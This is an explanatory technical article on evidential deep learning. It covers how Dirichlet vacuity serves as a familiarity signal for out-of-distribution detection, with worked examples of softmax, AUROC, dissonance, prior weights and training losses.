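# Evidential deep learning and Dirichlet vacuity as a familiarity signal for out-of-distribution detection

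## The problem vacuity is meant to solve

Evidential deep learning is a way of building neural-network classifiers that output both class probabilities and an estimate of how much evidence supports them. The network produces the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. Vacuity is the number of classes divided by the sum of those parameters. It is 1 when there is no evidence and close to 0 when there is a great deal. Engineers use vacuity mainly as a familiarity signal, because a high value should mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary classifiers lack such a signal because of the way they turn their outputs into probabilities.

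### Softmax and the lost total

A classifier for K classes ends in K raw outputs, one per class, also known as logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities in two steps. It raises e to the power of each output, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to 1. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses receives two photographs, with these invented outputs:

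| | Raw outputs (cat, dog, horse) | Exponentials | Total | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 2, 1, 0 | 7.4, 2.7, 1.0 | 11.1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Photograph B | 5, 4, 3 | 148.4, 54.6, 20.1 | 223.1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The sums of the exponentials differ by a factor of twenty, but the softmax probabilities are identical. Adding the same amount to every raw output multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If we read the exponentials as support for each class, softmax keeps each class's share of the support but discards the total.

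Scaling up the raw outputs does change the probabilities, because it widens the gaps between the outputs. Doubling photograph A's outputs to 4, 2, 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) traces part of ordinary classifiers' overconfidence to large outputs, which raise the top probability without changing the predicted class. A high softmax probability therefore means that one class's raw output is well above the others, whatever caused the gap.

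The total could be saved before the softmax division, but its meaning depends on how the network was trained. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, pointed out that an ordinary softmax classifier can already be viewed as a network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution, with the exponentials as parameters and the softmax probabilities as the mean. But the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't tie the total to anything in particular. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, formalized this link in a theorem under which every softmax network counts as a simplified kind of evidential classifier.

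When an input belongs to none of the classes, the K softmax probabilities must still sum to 1. The closest they can come to "none of these" is an even split, which is uncommon. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The network has learned features that separate cats from dogs, and if the airplane happens to share some of the features typical of one of them, the network assigns that class a high probability.

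Experiments show that a classifier can assign high probability to a class even when the input is unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of the digit 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probabilities in both ranges.

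Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network eventually drives the softmax probability of one class towards 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. An input scaled up far enough ends in a region where the network is a single linear function, and from there the gaps between the raw outputs grow in proportion to the scaling. The proof does not cover images directly, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values cannot. Measurements on images show a milder form of the same overconfidence. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave an average top probability of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs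 of house numbers. The average fell, but a single prediction of 0.80 would be unlikely to alert someone that the input was unfamiliar.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier trained on animals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that the field had no formal definition of OOD and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has almost none.

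Benchmarks usually count only inputs from new classes as out-of-distribution. A blurred photograph of a dog looks different from the training images, but "dog" is still the right answer, so benchmarks treat it as an in-distribution input that the classifier should label correctly. Someone whose classifier does badly on blurred images may want the detector to flag them, but a detector's published score doesn't measure how well it does this unless the test included blurred images.

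Near OOD inputs differ slightly in kind from the training data, and far OOD inputs differ greatly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put other photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, defines near OOD data as differing only in having new classes, and far OOD data as also looking clearly different. Neither rule is easy to apply to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand varied classes. The benchmark's makers sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so the "near" label there partly reflects how hard a test set is for those detectors.

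The same question arises for machines that learn to act. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy, a function from states to actions, to give the action a demonstrator took in each recorded state. When there are only a few possible actions (steer left, steer right, brake), the policy is a classifier and can end in a softmax layer. The recordings cover only the states the demonstrator visited, and the policy's own small errors can carry it into other states, a form of covariate shift. The policy has no example to imitate in those states, but softmax still yields an action, perhaps with a high probability. If a working familiarity signal flagged such states, the user could stop the machine or hand control to a person before it acts.

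### Measuring a detector with AUROC

An OOD detector gives each input a score, and a higher score should mean the input is less familiar. The standard measure of such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. For example, if three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

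AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five by a hundred would leave it at 0.83, so a detector can rank inputs well even if its individual scores mean nothing on their own. For example, the softmax digit classifier that gave noise an average top probability of 91% usually gave real digits a higher one, and Hendrycks and Gimpel could use that probability to separate noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Softmax is therefore still useful as a detector even though it loses the total, and any evidential method has to beat this baseline to be worth using.

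The baseline, the top softmax probability, leaves plenty of room for improvement. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.76 on near OOD images and 0.85 on far ones. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, it scored 0.80 on near images and 0.78 on far ones. They also tested the energy score, which uses the logarithm of the total that softmax divides out. On ImageNet, it reached 0.89 on far images but stayed at 0.76 on near ones. The total therefore carried some information about gross unfamiliarity, even though the network's training ignored it, but it did not improve detection of the harder, near images.

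AUROC averages over all possible alarm thresholds, so it can hide how a detector performs at the threshold used in practice. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, across 14 ImageNet models and several scores computed from their outputs, more than 60% of the OOD images also passed.

### A fair coin and an untossed coin

A single probability cannot distinguish between strong evidence that a coin is fair and no evidence about the coin at all. Suppose one coin has landed heads five hundred times in a thousand tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads is one half for both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calculates the extreme case, in which the average chance of heads is one half whether the coin is certainly fair or every possible bias is equally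 likely. The paper quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called these "two quite different states of knowledge".

Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair, comes from randomness, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a coin has never been tossed, its bias may be unknown, but a few hundred tosses would remove most of that uncertainty. In a classifier, a scrawl halfway between a 0 and a 6 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a letter from an alphabet absent from the training data should cause epistemic uncertainty. Softmax might assign 0.5 to each of two classes in either case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen, et al., 2024) treats vacuity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and distinguishes it from dissonance, which measures conflict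 between classes that each have evidence.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the kind of input and the family of models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when each example has one measurement but can be separated when a second is added, so the apparent randomness was due to missing information.

Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty is the right thing to measure for OOD detection. Malinin and Gales separate out a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for a mismatch between training and test data. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, a model's uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks to zero, even though OOD inputs still exist. They trained a Bayesian output layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and its OOD detection got worse as the training data grew. Their criticism is of methods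 that represent uncertainty as a spread over parameters. Vacuity does not come from such a spread, so the experiment does not show whether it has the same problem, but there is still the question of why a quantity learned from familiar data alone should respond to unfamiliar data.

### The Dirichlet distribution as counts

The Dirichlet distribution keeps the information that a single set of probabilities loses, and it is easiest to understand as a tally. It has one positive parameter, α_k, for each class k. The tally starts with one imaginary observation of each class, so for cats, dogs and horses the parameters are (1, 1, 1). This is the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every possible set of class probabilities is equally likely. Each real observation then adds 1 to the parameter of its class, so after four cats and one dog the parameters are (5, 2, 1).

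Dividing each parameter by the sum gives the mean, here 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, which is the best single estimate of the class probabilities. The horse gets 1/8 because of its imaginary observation. The sum, 8, is the Dirichlet strength S, the total number of observations including the imaginary ones.

The formula follows from the counting. The density that the distribution assigns to a set of probabilities p_1, …, p_K is proportional to

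p_1^(α_1 − 1) × p_2^(α_2 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

Each exponent is the number of real observations of that class. The product is therefore the chance of seeing those observations in that order if p_1, …, p_K were the true probabilities. Probabilities that make the observations more likely get a higher density.

The two coins now have different parameters, (1, 1) for the untossed coin and (501, 501) for the coin with five hundred heads and five hundred tails. The mean chance of heads is one half for both, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the untossed coin and 0.016 for the other.

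An evidential network outputs such parameters for each input. In Sensoy and colleagues' method, it produces a non-negative number for each class, the evidence e_k, and adds 1 to get α_k. The comparison with coin tosses is looser here because the evidence is the output of a learned function, not a count. Evidence of 40 for "cat" does not mean that the training data held forty similar cats, and the number is only as good as the training. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude that it is not. They also observe that OOD detection needs only relative values, with higher scores for less familiar inputs, which is the property that AUROC measures.

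### Origins

Ordinary probability can't represent ignorance separately, because all belief must be divided among single outcomes. The theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in works of 1968 and 1976 assigns belief masses to sets of outcomes as well as to single ones. Someone judging a blurry photograph might put 0.5 on "cat", 0.2 on "cat or dog" and 0.3 on the full set of classes, where the last mass means "I do not know". Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, from 2001, connects such masses to Dirichlet distributions. Evidential networks use a version that allows mass only on the K single classes and on the full set. The mass on the full set is the uncertainty mass, or vacuity, and it sums to 1 with the K belief masses.

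Two proposals brought Dirichlet outputs into deep learning in 2018. One of them, Prior Networks, started from Bayesian statistics instead of belief masses. Malinin and Gales trained the network towards a sharp Dirichlet distribution on familiar inputs and towards the uniform one on OOD samples. It detected OOD images better than earlier methods in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, the training requires OOD samples, and Hayta and colleagues note that these are unavailable in many applications.

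Sensoy and colleagues built on subjective logic, named their method evidential deep learning and trained without OOD samples. They replaced the softmax layer with one that outputs evidence, and their network's uncertainty on the rotated digit rose steeply after about 50 degrees. Their loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the wrong ones, but only on training inputs, so any drop in evidence on an unfamiliar input is a side effect.

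## Computing vacuity from a network's output

An evidential network replaces the final softmax layer with an evidential head, which turns the raw outputs into evidence. Computing vacuity from this evidence takes only a few additions and one division, so it adds almost no computation to a normal prediction.

### From raw outputs to evidence

Raw outputs can be negative but evidence cannot, so the head passes each raw output o through a function that never goes below zero. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, list three common choices:

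- ReLU, max(0, o), sets negative outputs to 0.
- Softplus, log(1 + exp(o)), almost matches ReLU for large outputs, but it gives a small positive number where ReLU gives 0.
- The exponential, exp(o), is also always positive and grows far faster.

The table below applies them to photographs A and B from the softmax example and to an invented photograph C. Softmax gives all three the same probabilities. Each cell shows the total evidence, followed by the vacuity in brackets, which is 3 / (total evidence + 3).

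| | Raw outputs (cat, dog, horse) | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 2, 1, 0 | 3.0 (0.50) | 4.1 (0.42) | 11.1 (0.21) |
| Photograph B | 5, 4, 3 | 12.0 (0.20) | 12.1 (0.20) | 223.1 (0.01) |
| Photograph C | −1, −2, −3 | 0 (1.00) | 0.5 (0.86) | 0.6 (0.84) |

Vacuity distinguishes the photographs with any of these functions, but its values differ greatly from one function to another. A raw output of 10 gives 10 units of evidence under ReLU and about 22,000 under the exponential, so a vacuity of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing which function produced it. The table also uses the same raw outputs for every function, whereas networks trained with different functions would learn different raw outputs.

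The choice of evidence function can change which of two inputs looks less familiar. If one input has raw outputs (5, −5, −5) and another has (3, 3, 3), ReLU gives the first less total evidence (5 against 9) and therefore higher vacuity. The exponential reverses the order, because it gives the first input more evidence (about 148 against 60). Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, switching functions can change a detector's AUROC even if the raw outputs stay the same.

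Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a comparison of OOD detectors, still uses it. Gao and colleagues write that researchers prefer softplus or the exponential in most recent work, although ReLU appears most often in their own table of applications. *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the exponential because it appeared more stable than ReLU.

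Researchers disagree about which function is best. Pandey and Yu favour the exponential because ReLU turns every negative output into zero. With ReLU, photograph C would get a vacuity of 1 whether its outputs were around −2 or around −200, and a network can't learn from a training example to which it gives no evidence (see the section on training). *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) ranks the three functions in the same order. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, prefer softplus. They argue that the exponential favours one class too heavily and makes the network overconfident, and in their experiments replacing it with softplus improved OOD detection. Both findings can be right, because Pandey and Yu were mainly trying to explain poor classification accuracy, and the function that trains the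 most accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give the best familiarity signal.

### From evidence to vacuity

Once the head has produced evidence e_1, …, e_K, the rest is arithmetic:

1. Dirichlet parameters: α_k = e_k + 1.
2. Dirichlet strength: S = α_1 + … + α_K, which equals the total evidence plus K.
3. Belief masses: b_k = e_k / S.
4. Vacuity: u = K / S.
5. Expected probabilities: p_k = α_k / S.

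The beliefs and the vacuity always sum to 1. The beliefs add up to the total evidence divided by S, and the vacuity is K divided by S, so their sum is (total evidence + K) / S. This equals 1 because S is the total evidence plus K.

The probability of each class is its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity. Since α_k is e_k + 1, the probability p_k is e_k / S + 1 / S, which equals b_k + u / K. The share u / K is tiny when there is plenty of evidence, so the probabilities nearly match the beliefs. With no evidence, every belief is zero and each class has probability 1/K.

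Reversing these steps recovers the evidence from the beliefs and vacuity. Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example with a belief of 0.8 in the first class and a vacuity of 0.2. The strength is 10 / 0.2 = 50, so the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. In general, the total evidence is K × (1/u − 1). For four classes, a vacuity of 0.5 corresponds to 4 units of evidence, 0.1 to 36, and 0.01 to 396. Small differences in vacuity near zero can therefore correspond to large differences in evidence.

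### Four worked cases

Suppose a classifier has four classes and gives these amounts of evidence to four inputs:

| Evidence | S | Beliefs | Vacuity | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 0.90, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 40 | 0.225 each | 0.10 | 0.25 each |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 each | 1.00 | 0.25 each |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.33, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

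Inputs with evidence (9, 9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both have an expected probability of 0.25 for every class. Any score computed from those probabilities alone is therefore the same for both, including the top probability and the entropy of the mean, which measures how evenly the expected probabilities are spread. The vacuity is 0.10 for the first input and 1 for the second, because the first has 36 units of evidence in total and the second has none.

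Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, not on how that evidence is distributed among the classes. The evidence vectors (36, 0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9, 9) both give a vacuity of 0.10, although the first clearly favors one class and the second leaves all four tied. Low vacuity alone therefore doesn't show that a prediction is safe.

The added 1s lower the expected probability of a class that has all the evidence. For an input with evidence (2, 0, 0, 0), the first class has an expected probability of only (2 + 1)/(2 + 4) = 0.50, because the four added 1s outweigh the two units of evidence.

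### Dissonance

Dissonance measures the conflict that vacuity misses. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, define both quantities within subjective logic. Dissonance starts from the balance between two beliefs:

Bal(b_j, b_k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k).

This is 1 when the beliefs are equal and falls towards 0 as one comes to dominate. If either belief is zero, the balance is 0. For each class k, the next step is to average its balance with the other classes, weighting each of them by its belief. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by b_k:

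diss = Σ_k b_k × [Σ_{j≠k} b_j Bal(b_j, b_k)] / [Σ_{j≠k} b_j].

For evidence (9, 9, 9, 9), every belief is 0.225 and every balance is 1, so every average is also 1. The dissonance is 4 × 0.225 × 1 = 0.90. For the other three inputs it is 0, because conflict requires evidence for at least two classes. In those cases the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to set the result to 0 explicitly.

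Partial conflict gives dissonance values in between. With evidence (24, 12, 0, 0), the strength is again 40 and the vacuity again 0.10. The two nonzero beliefs are 0.6 and 0.3, their balance is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67, and the dissonance is 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60. Evidence of (18, 18, 0, 0) gives a dissonance of 0.90, the same as the four-way tie, so dissonance does not show how many classes are in conflict.

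Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, proved that vacuity and dissonance never add up to more than 1, so an input cannot score high on both. In their tests on six graph datasets, where the inputs are linked nodes, dissonance was best at finding misclassified nodes and vacuity was best at finding OOD ones. Their training method deliberately lowered the evidence for nodes far from any labelled node, which explains part of vacuity's success. Aguilar and colleagues found the same division in an image classifier that learned its classes in stages. Vacuity was a good OOD detector, while dissonance had trouble separating images of earlier classes from images of classes the network had not been trained on.

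### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the mean class probabilities p_k is −Σ_k p_k log p_k. With logarithms to base K, the number of classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the usual way to split this total into two parts. The first is the entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. This uncertainty about the class would remain even if the true probabilities were known, so researchers treat it as aleatoric. The rest is the mutual information between the class and the unknown probabilities, which they treat as epistemic.

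For a Dirichlet distribution, the average entropy is exactly Σ_k p_k [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_k + 1)], where ψ is the digamma function. When the parameters are whole numbers, the bracket equals 1/(α_k + 1) + … + 1/S. For an input without evidence, every α_k is 1 and S is 4, so the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.083 in natural logarithms. The entropy of the mean is log 4 = 1.386. The difference is 0.303, and dividing it by log 4 to return to the 0-to-1 scale gives a mutual information of 0.22. For evidence (9, 9, 9, 9), the sum runs from 1/11 to 1/40 and equals 1.350, so the mutual information is only 0.03.

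| Evidence | Top probability | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36, 0, 0, 0 | 0.925 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither entropy nor mutual information can tell conflicting evidence from missing evidence. They are right about entropy. They reject mutual information because it is low in both cases, but the two values, 0.22 and 0.03, differ by a factor of about eight, and a detector that ranks inputs needs only that difference. On these four inputs, mutual information gives nearly the same ranking as vacuity.

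Vacuity and mutual information can still rank inputs differently, because mutual information depends on how the evidence is divided among the classes as well as on the total. For example, evidence of (10, 10, 10, 10) gives a lower vacuity than (36, 0, 0, 0) (0.09 against 0.10) but a slightly higher mutual information (0.024 against 0.023).

Mutual information is also harder to interpret. With no evidence, it is 0.22 for four classes and 0.09 for a hundred, while vacuity is 1 in both cases. These values are not its maximum. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) notes that mutual information tends to rise as the Dirichlet parameters fall towards 0. Parameters below 1 describe a belief that one class is almost certain, but leave open which one. The standard evidential head never produces such parameters, because it adds 1 to non-negative evidence.

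### The prior weight

That added 1 is a choice. In subjective logic the general rule is

α_k = e_k + a_k W, which gives u = W / (total evidence + W).

Here a_k is the base rate, the probability of class k before any evidence, and W is the prior weight, which sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the base rates. The base rates sum to 1, so changing them changes the expected probabilities but not the vacuity u. Sensoy and colleagues set every base rate to 1/K and W to K, so a_k W = 1 and u = K / S.

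Setting W = K gives an input without evidence the uniform Dirichlet distribution, but it also makes the prior weight grow with the number of classes. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, call W = K "unnatural" for large sets of classes. In their example, one of a hundred possible events has occurred a hundred times and the others have never occurred. With W = 100, the expected probability of that event is 101/200, about one half, and the vacuity is 0.50. With W = 2, the normal value for two classes, the probability would be 0.98 and the vacuity 0.02. However, with W = 2 and more than two classes, the starting distribution is no longer uniform.

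Their solution is a weight that shrinks as evidence arrives:

W = (K + 2K × total evidence) / (1 + K × total evidence).

The prior weight equals K when there is no evidence and quickly approaches 2 as evidence grows. With a hundred classes, one unit of evidence reduces it from 100 to about 3. For the four-class input with evidence (2, 0, 0, 0), the weight is 2.2 and the vacuity is 0.53, compared with 0.67 when the weight is fixed at 4.

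Chen and colleagues use the hundred-class example to criticize evidential networks and propose tuning W as a hyperparameter. As W increases, the expected probabilities depend less on each class's share of the evidence and more on the amount of evidence. At W = 0, they depend only on the shares, as in softmax, and vacuity is always 0.

The example applies less to networks than to real observations because a network's evidence has no fixed unit. With W = 100, a network can reach a probability of 0.98 by producing about 4,850 units of evidence for one class. This takes a raw output of about 8.5 with an exponential head, but about 4,850 with a ReLU head. The disadvantage of setting W = K therefore depends partly on the evidence function.

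Changing W cannot improve a trained network's vacuity ranking. For any fixed positive W, more evidence means lower vacuity, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. The shrinking weight also preserves the order. A different W can help only by changing what the network learns in training. All this assumes that K is the same for every input. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) shows that breaking this assumption distorts test results. The section on alarm thresholds covers this error.

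Gao and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" to measure epistemic uncertainty as the inverse of total evidence, as K / S does. They argue that the idea does not come from the basic principles of subjective logic and often works poorly in practice. Three of the survey's four authors also proposed making W adjustable. The first objection seems too strong, because subjective logic does define the uncertainty mass as W / (total evidence + W), and Jøsang, who founded it, calls that mass epistemic uncertainty. The theory leaves open the value of W and whether a network's outputs should count as evidence. Experiments can test the second objection, but their results depend heavily on how the network learned to produce its evidence.

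## Training the network to produce evidence

A label records an example's class but not how much evidence the network should produce for that class. The amount depends on the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and small changes to this loss can greatly alter vacuity.

### Three losses

Sensoy and colleagues derived three candidate losses. Each takes the Dirichlet parameters for one training example and the example's right class, written c here:

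- The marginal-likelihood loss is log S − log α_c, the negative logarithm of the right class's expected probability.
- The expected cross-entropy is ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), where ψ is again the digamma function. It averages the usual cross-entropy over all possible sets of class probabilities, weighted by the Dirichlet density.
- The expected squared error averages the squared distance between the class probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

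The marginal-likelihood loss is ordinary cross-entropy with α_k / S in place of the softmax probabilities. This makes the total S affect training, because evidence for the right class has to outweigh the 1s added to each class's evidence.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because it worked best in their experiments. The other two losses produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results, and they left the theoretical reasons to later work. The squared error also splits into two parts that are easy to interpret. The average squared distance from a point equals the squared distance from the mean to that point plus the variance, so the loss is

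Σ_k [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1)],

where y_k is the label and p_k is the expected probability α_k / S. The first part is the error of the expected probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence accumulates if the class shares stay the same. On its own, the variance part would favour more evidence even for a wrong answer. Sensoy and colleagues proved that it is always smaller than the error part. They also proved that the error falls when the right class gains evidence or when the strongest wrong class loses some.

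For the four-class input with evidence (36, 0, 0, 0), α = (37, 1, 1, 1), and the expected probabilities are 0.925 for class 1 and 0.025 for each of the others. If class 1 is the true class, the squared errors are 0.075² for class 1 and 0.025² for each of the others, which sum to 0.0075. The variance part adds 0.0035, for a loss of about 0.011. If class 2 is the true class, the squared errors for classes 1 and 2 are 0.925² and 0.975², and the loss is about 1.81. The table compares these values with the other two losses and with the loss for an input with no evidence.

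| | Evidence (36, 0, 0, 0), class 1 right | Evidence (36, 0, 0, 0), class 2 right | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.08 | 3.69 | 1.39 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.08 | 4.25 | 1.83 |
| Expected squared error | 0.011 | 1.81 | 0.90 |

All three losses penalize a prediction with no evidence more than a confident right answer and less than a confident wrong one. A network can therefore reduce its loss by producing no evidence for training examples that it would otherwise get wrong.

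### The penalty on wrong evidence

A network trained with these losses still produces some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circular stroke, which is good evidence for the digit 0 but also appears in some 6s. If such 6s are rare, removing the evidence this stroke gives for 0 would raise the loss on the many 0s by more than it lowered the loss on the few 6s. They accept this as long as the correct class still gets the most evidence. But when the network cannot classify an image correctly, they want the total evidence to shrink to zero, so they add a penalty to the loss.

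The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It compares the network's Dirichlet distribution with the uniform one, after a masking step that resets the right class's parameter to 1. Because of the masking, evidence for the right class costs nothing. If α̃_k are the masked parameters and S̃ is their sum, the penalty is

log [Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) × Π_k Γ(α̃_k))] + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1) [ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃)],

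where Γ is the gamma function, equal to (n − 1)! for a whole number n.

In the worked example, suppose again that class 2 is right. Its parameter is already 1, so masking leaves (37, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. The first term of the penalty is log(39 × 38 × 37 / 6) = 9.12 and the second is −36 × (1/37 + 1/38 + 1/39) = −2.84, so the penalty is about 6.28. If class 1 is right, masking changes the parameters to (1, 1, 1, 1) and the penalty is zero.

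At full strength the penalty would outweigh the squared error of 1.81 more than three times over. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, it could push the network towards giving no evidence for anything. Sensoy and colleagues therefore multiply it by a regularisation weight that warms up over ten epochs (passes through the training data):

λ_t = min(1, t/10), where t is the epoch number.

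The total loss for the wrong answer in the example is then 2.44 at epoch 1 and 8.09 from epoch 10 onwards. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a standard evidential network reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the warm-up, but only 75% when the weight was 1 from the start.

### Training examples stuck at zero evidence

Even with a warm-up, some training examples can end up with no evidence and stay that way. Training adjusts a network by following gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes. Pandey and Yu proved that an example with zero evidence for every class produces a zero gradient, whatever its label. The gradient for each raw output is the slope of the evidence function multiplied by the effect of that class's evidence on the loss. ReLU's slope is exactly 0 for negative outputs. The slopes of softplus and the exponential are never exactly 0, but they approach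 0 as the evidence approaches 0.

The worked example shows how an input gets into this region. Suppose the head uses ReLU, the loss is the marginal likelihood, and class 2 is correct but has a negative raw output. The gradient for class 1's raw output is 1/S = 1/40, so training slowly lowers it until class 1 has no evidence left. The gradient for class 2's raw output is 0, so training does not raise it. After that, only updates from other examples can change the outputs for this one. The KL penalty removes the evidence for class 1 faster but cannot raise class 2's output, because it acts only on wrong classes. A softmax classifier avoids the problem because its gradient for the correct class is that class's probability minus 1, which stays large in magnitude as long as the prediction is wrong.

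An example stuck in this way keeps a vacuity of 1 no matter how often the network trains on it, so vacuity wrongly indicates that the input is completely unfamiliar.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the effect with four images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network with a ReLU head and the squared-error loss, without the KL penalty. The network learned two of the images, but its evidence for the other two fell to zero within a few iterations and was still zero after a hundred. The same network with a softmax layer soon classified all four correctly.

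They then counted the affected examples among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, using the marginal-likelihood loss and a full KL weight of 1. After 200 epochs, all 50,000 had a vacuity of at least 0.99 with ReLU, as did 48,318 with the exponential and 29,483 with softplus. The effect on test accuracy depended strongly on the KL weight:

| Maximum KL weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with Pandey and Yu's correction |
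|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.001 | 61.3% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 68.6% |

An ordinary softmax network scored 75.7%, and guessing would score 1%. So the weight of 1 that Sensoy and colleagues used for ten classes works very badly for a hundred.

These results only partly support Pandey and Yu's preference for the exponential. It was the most accurate of the three functions at low KL weights, but softplus did better at weights of 0.1 and 1. Their theoretical argument is that the exponential has a steeper slope where evidence is low, but its slope is 1 + exp(o) times softplus's, which is at most twice as steep for negative outputs and almost the same for very negative ones. The exponential has a much larger advantage in correcting strong evidence for a wrong class. In the worked example,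 it raises the gradient for class 1's raw output from 1/40 to 36/40.

The choice of loss also affects accuracy, but no one loss was best in every setting Pandey and Yu tested. On CIFAR-100, with the exponential activation and a KL weight of 0.001, the squared error reached 43%, while the other two losses reached 76%. Pandey and Yu attribute this gap to the fact that the squared error can never exceed 2, so the KL penalty easily dominates it. On CIFAR-10, with ReLU and no penalty, the squared error, which Sensoy and colleagues chose, reached 95%, compared with 79% for the expected cross-entropy and 44% for the marginal likelihood.

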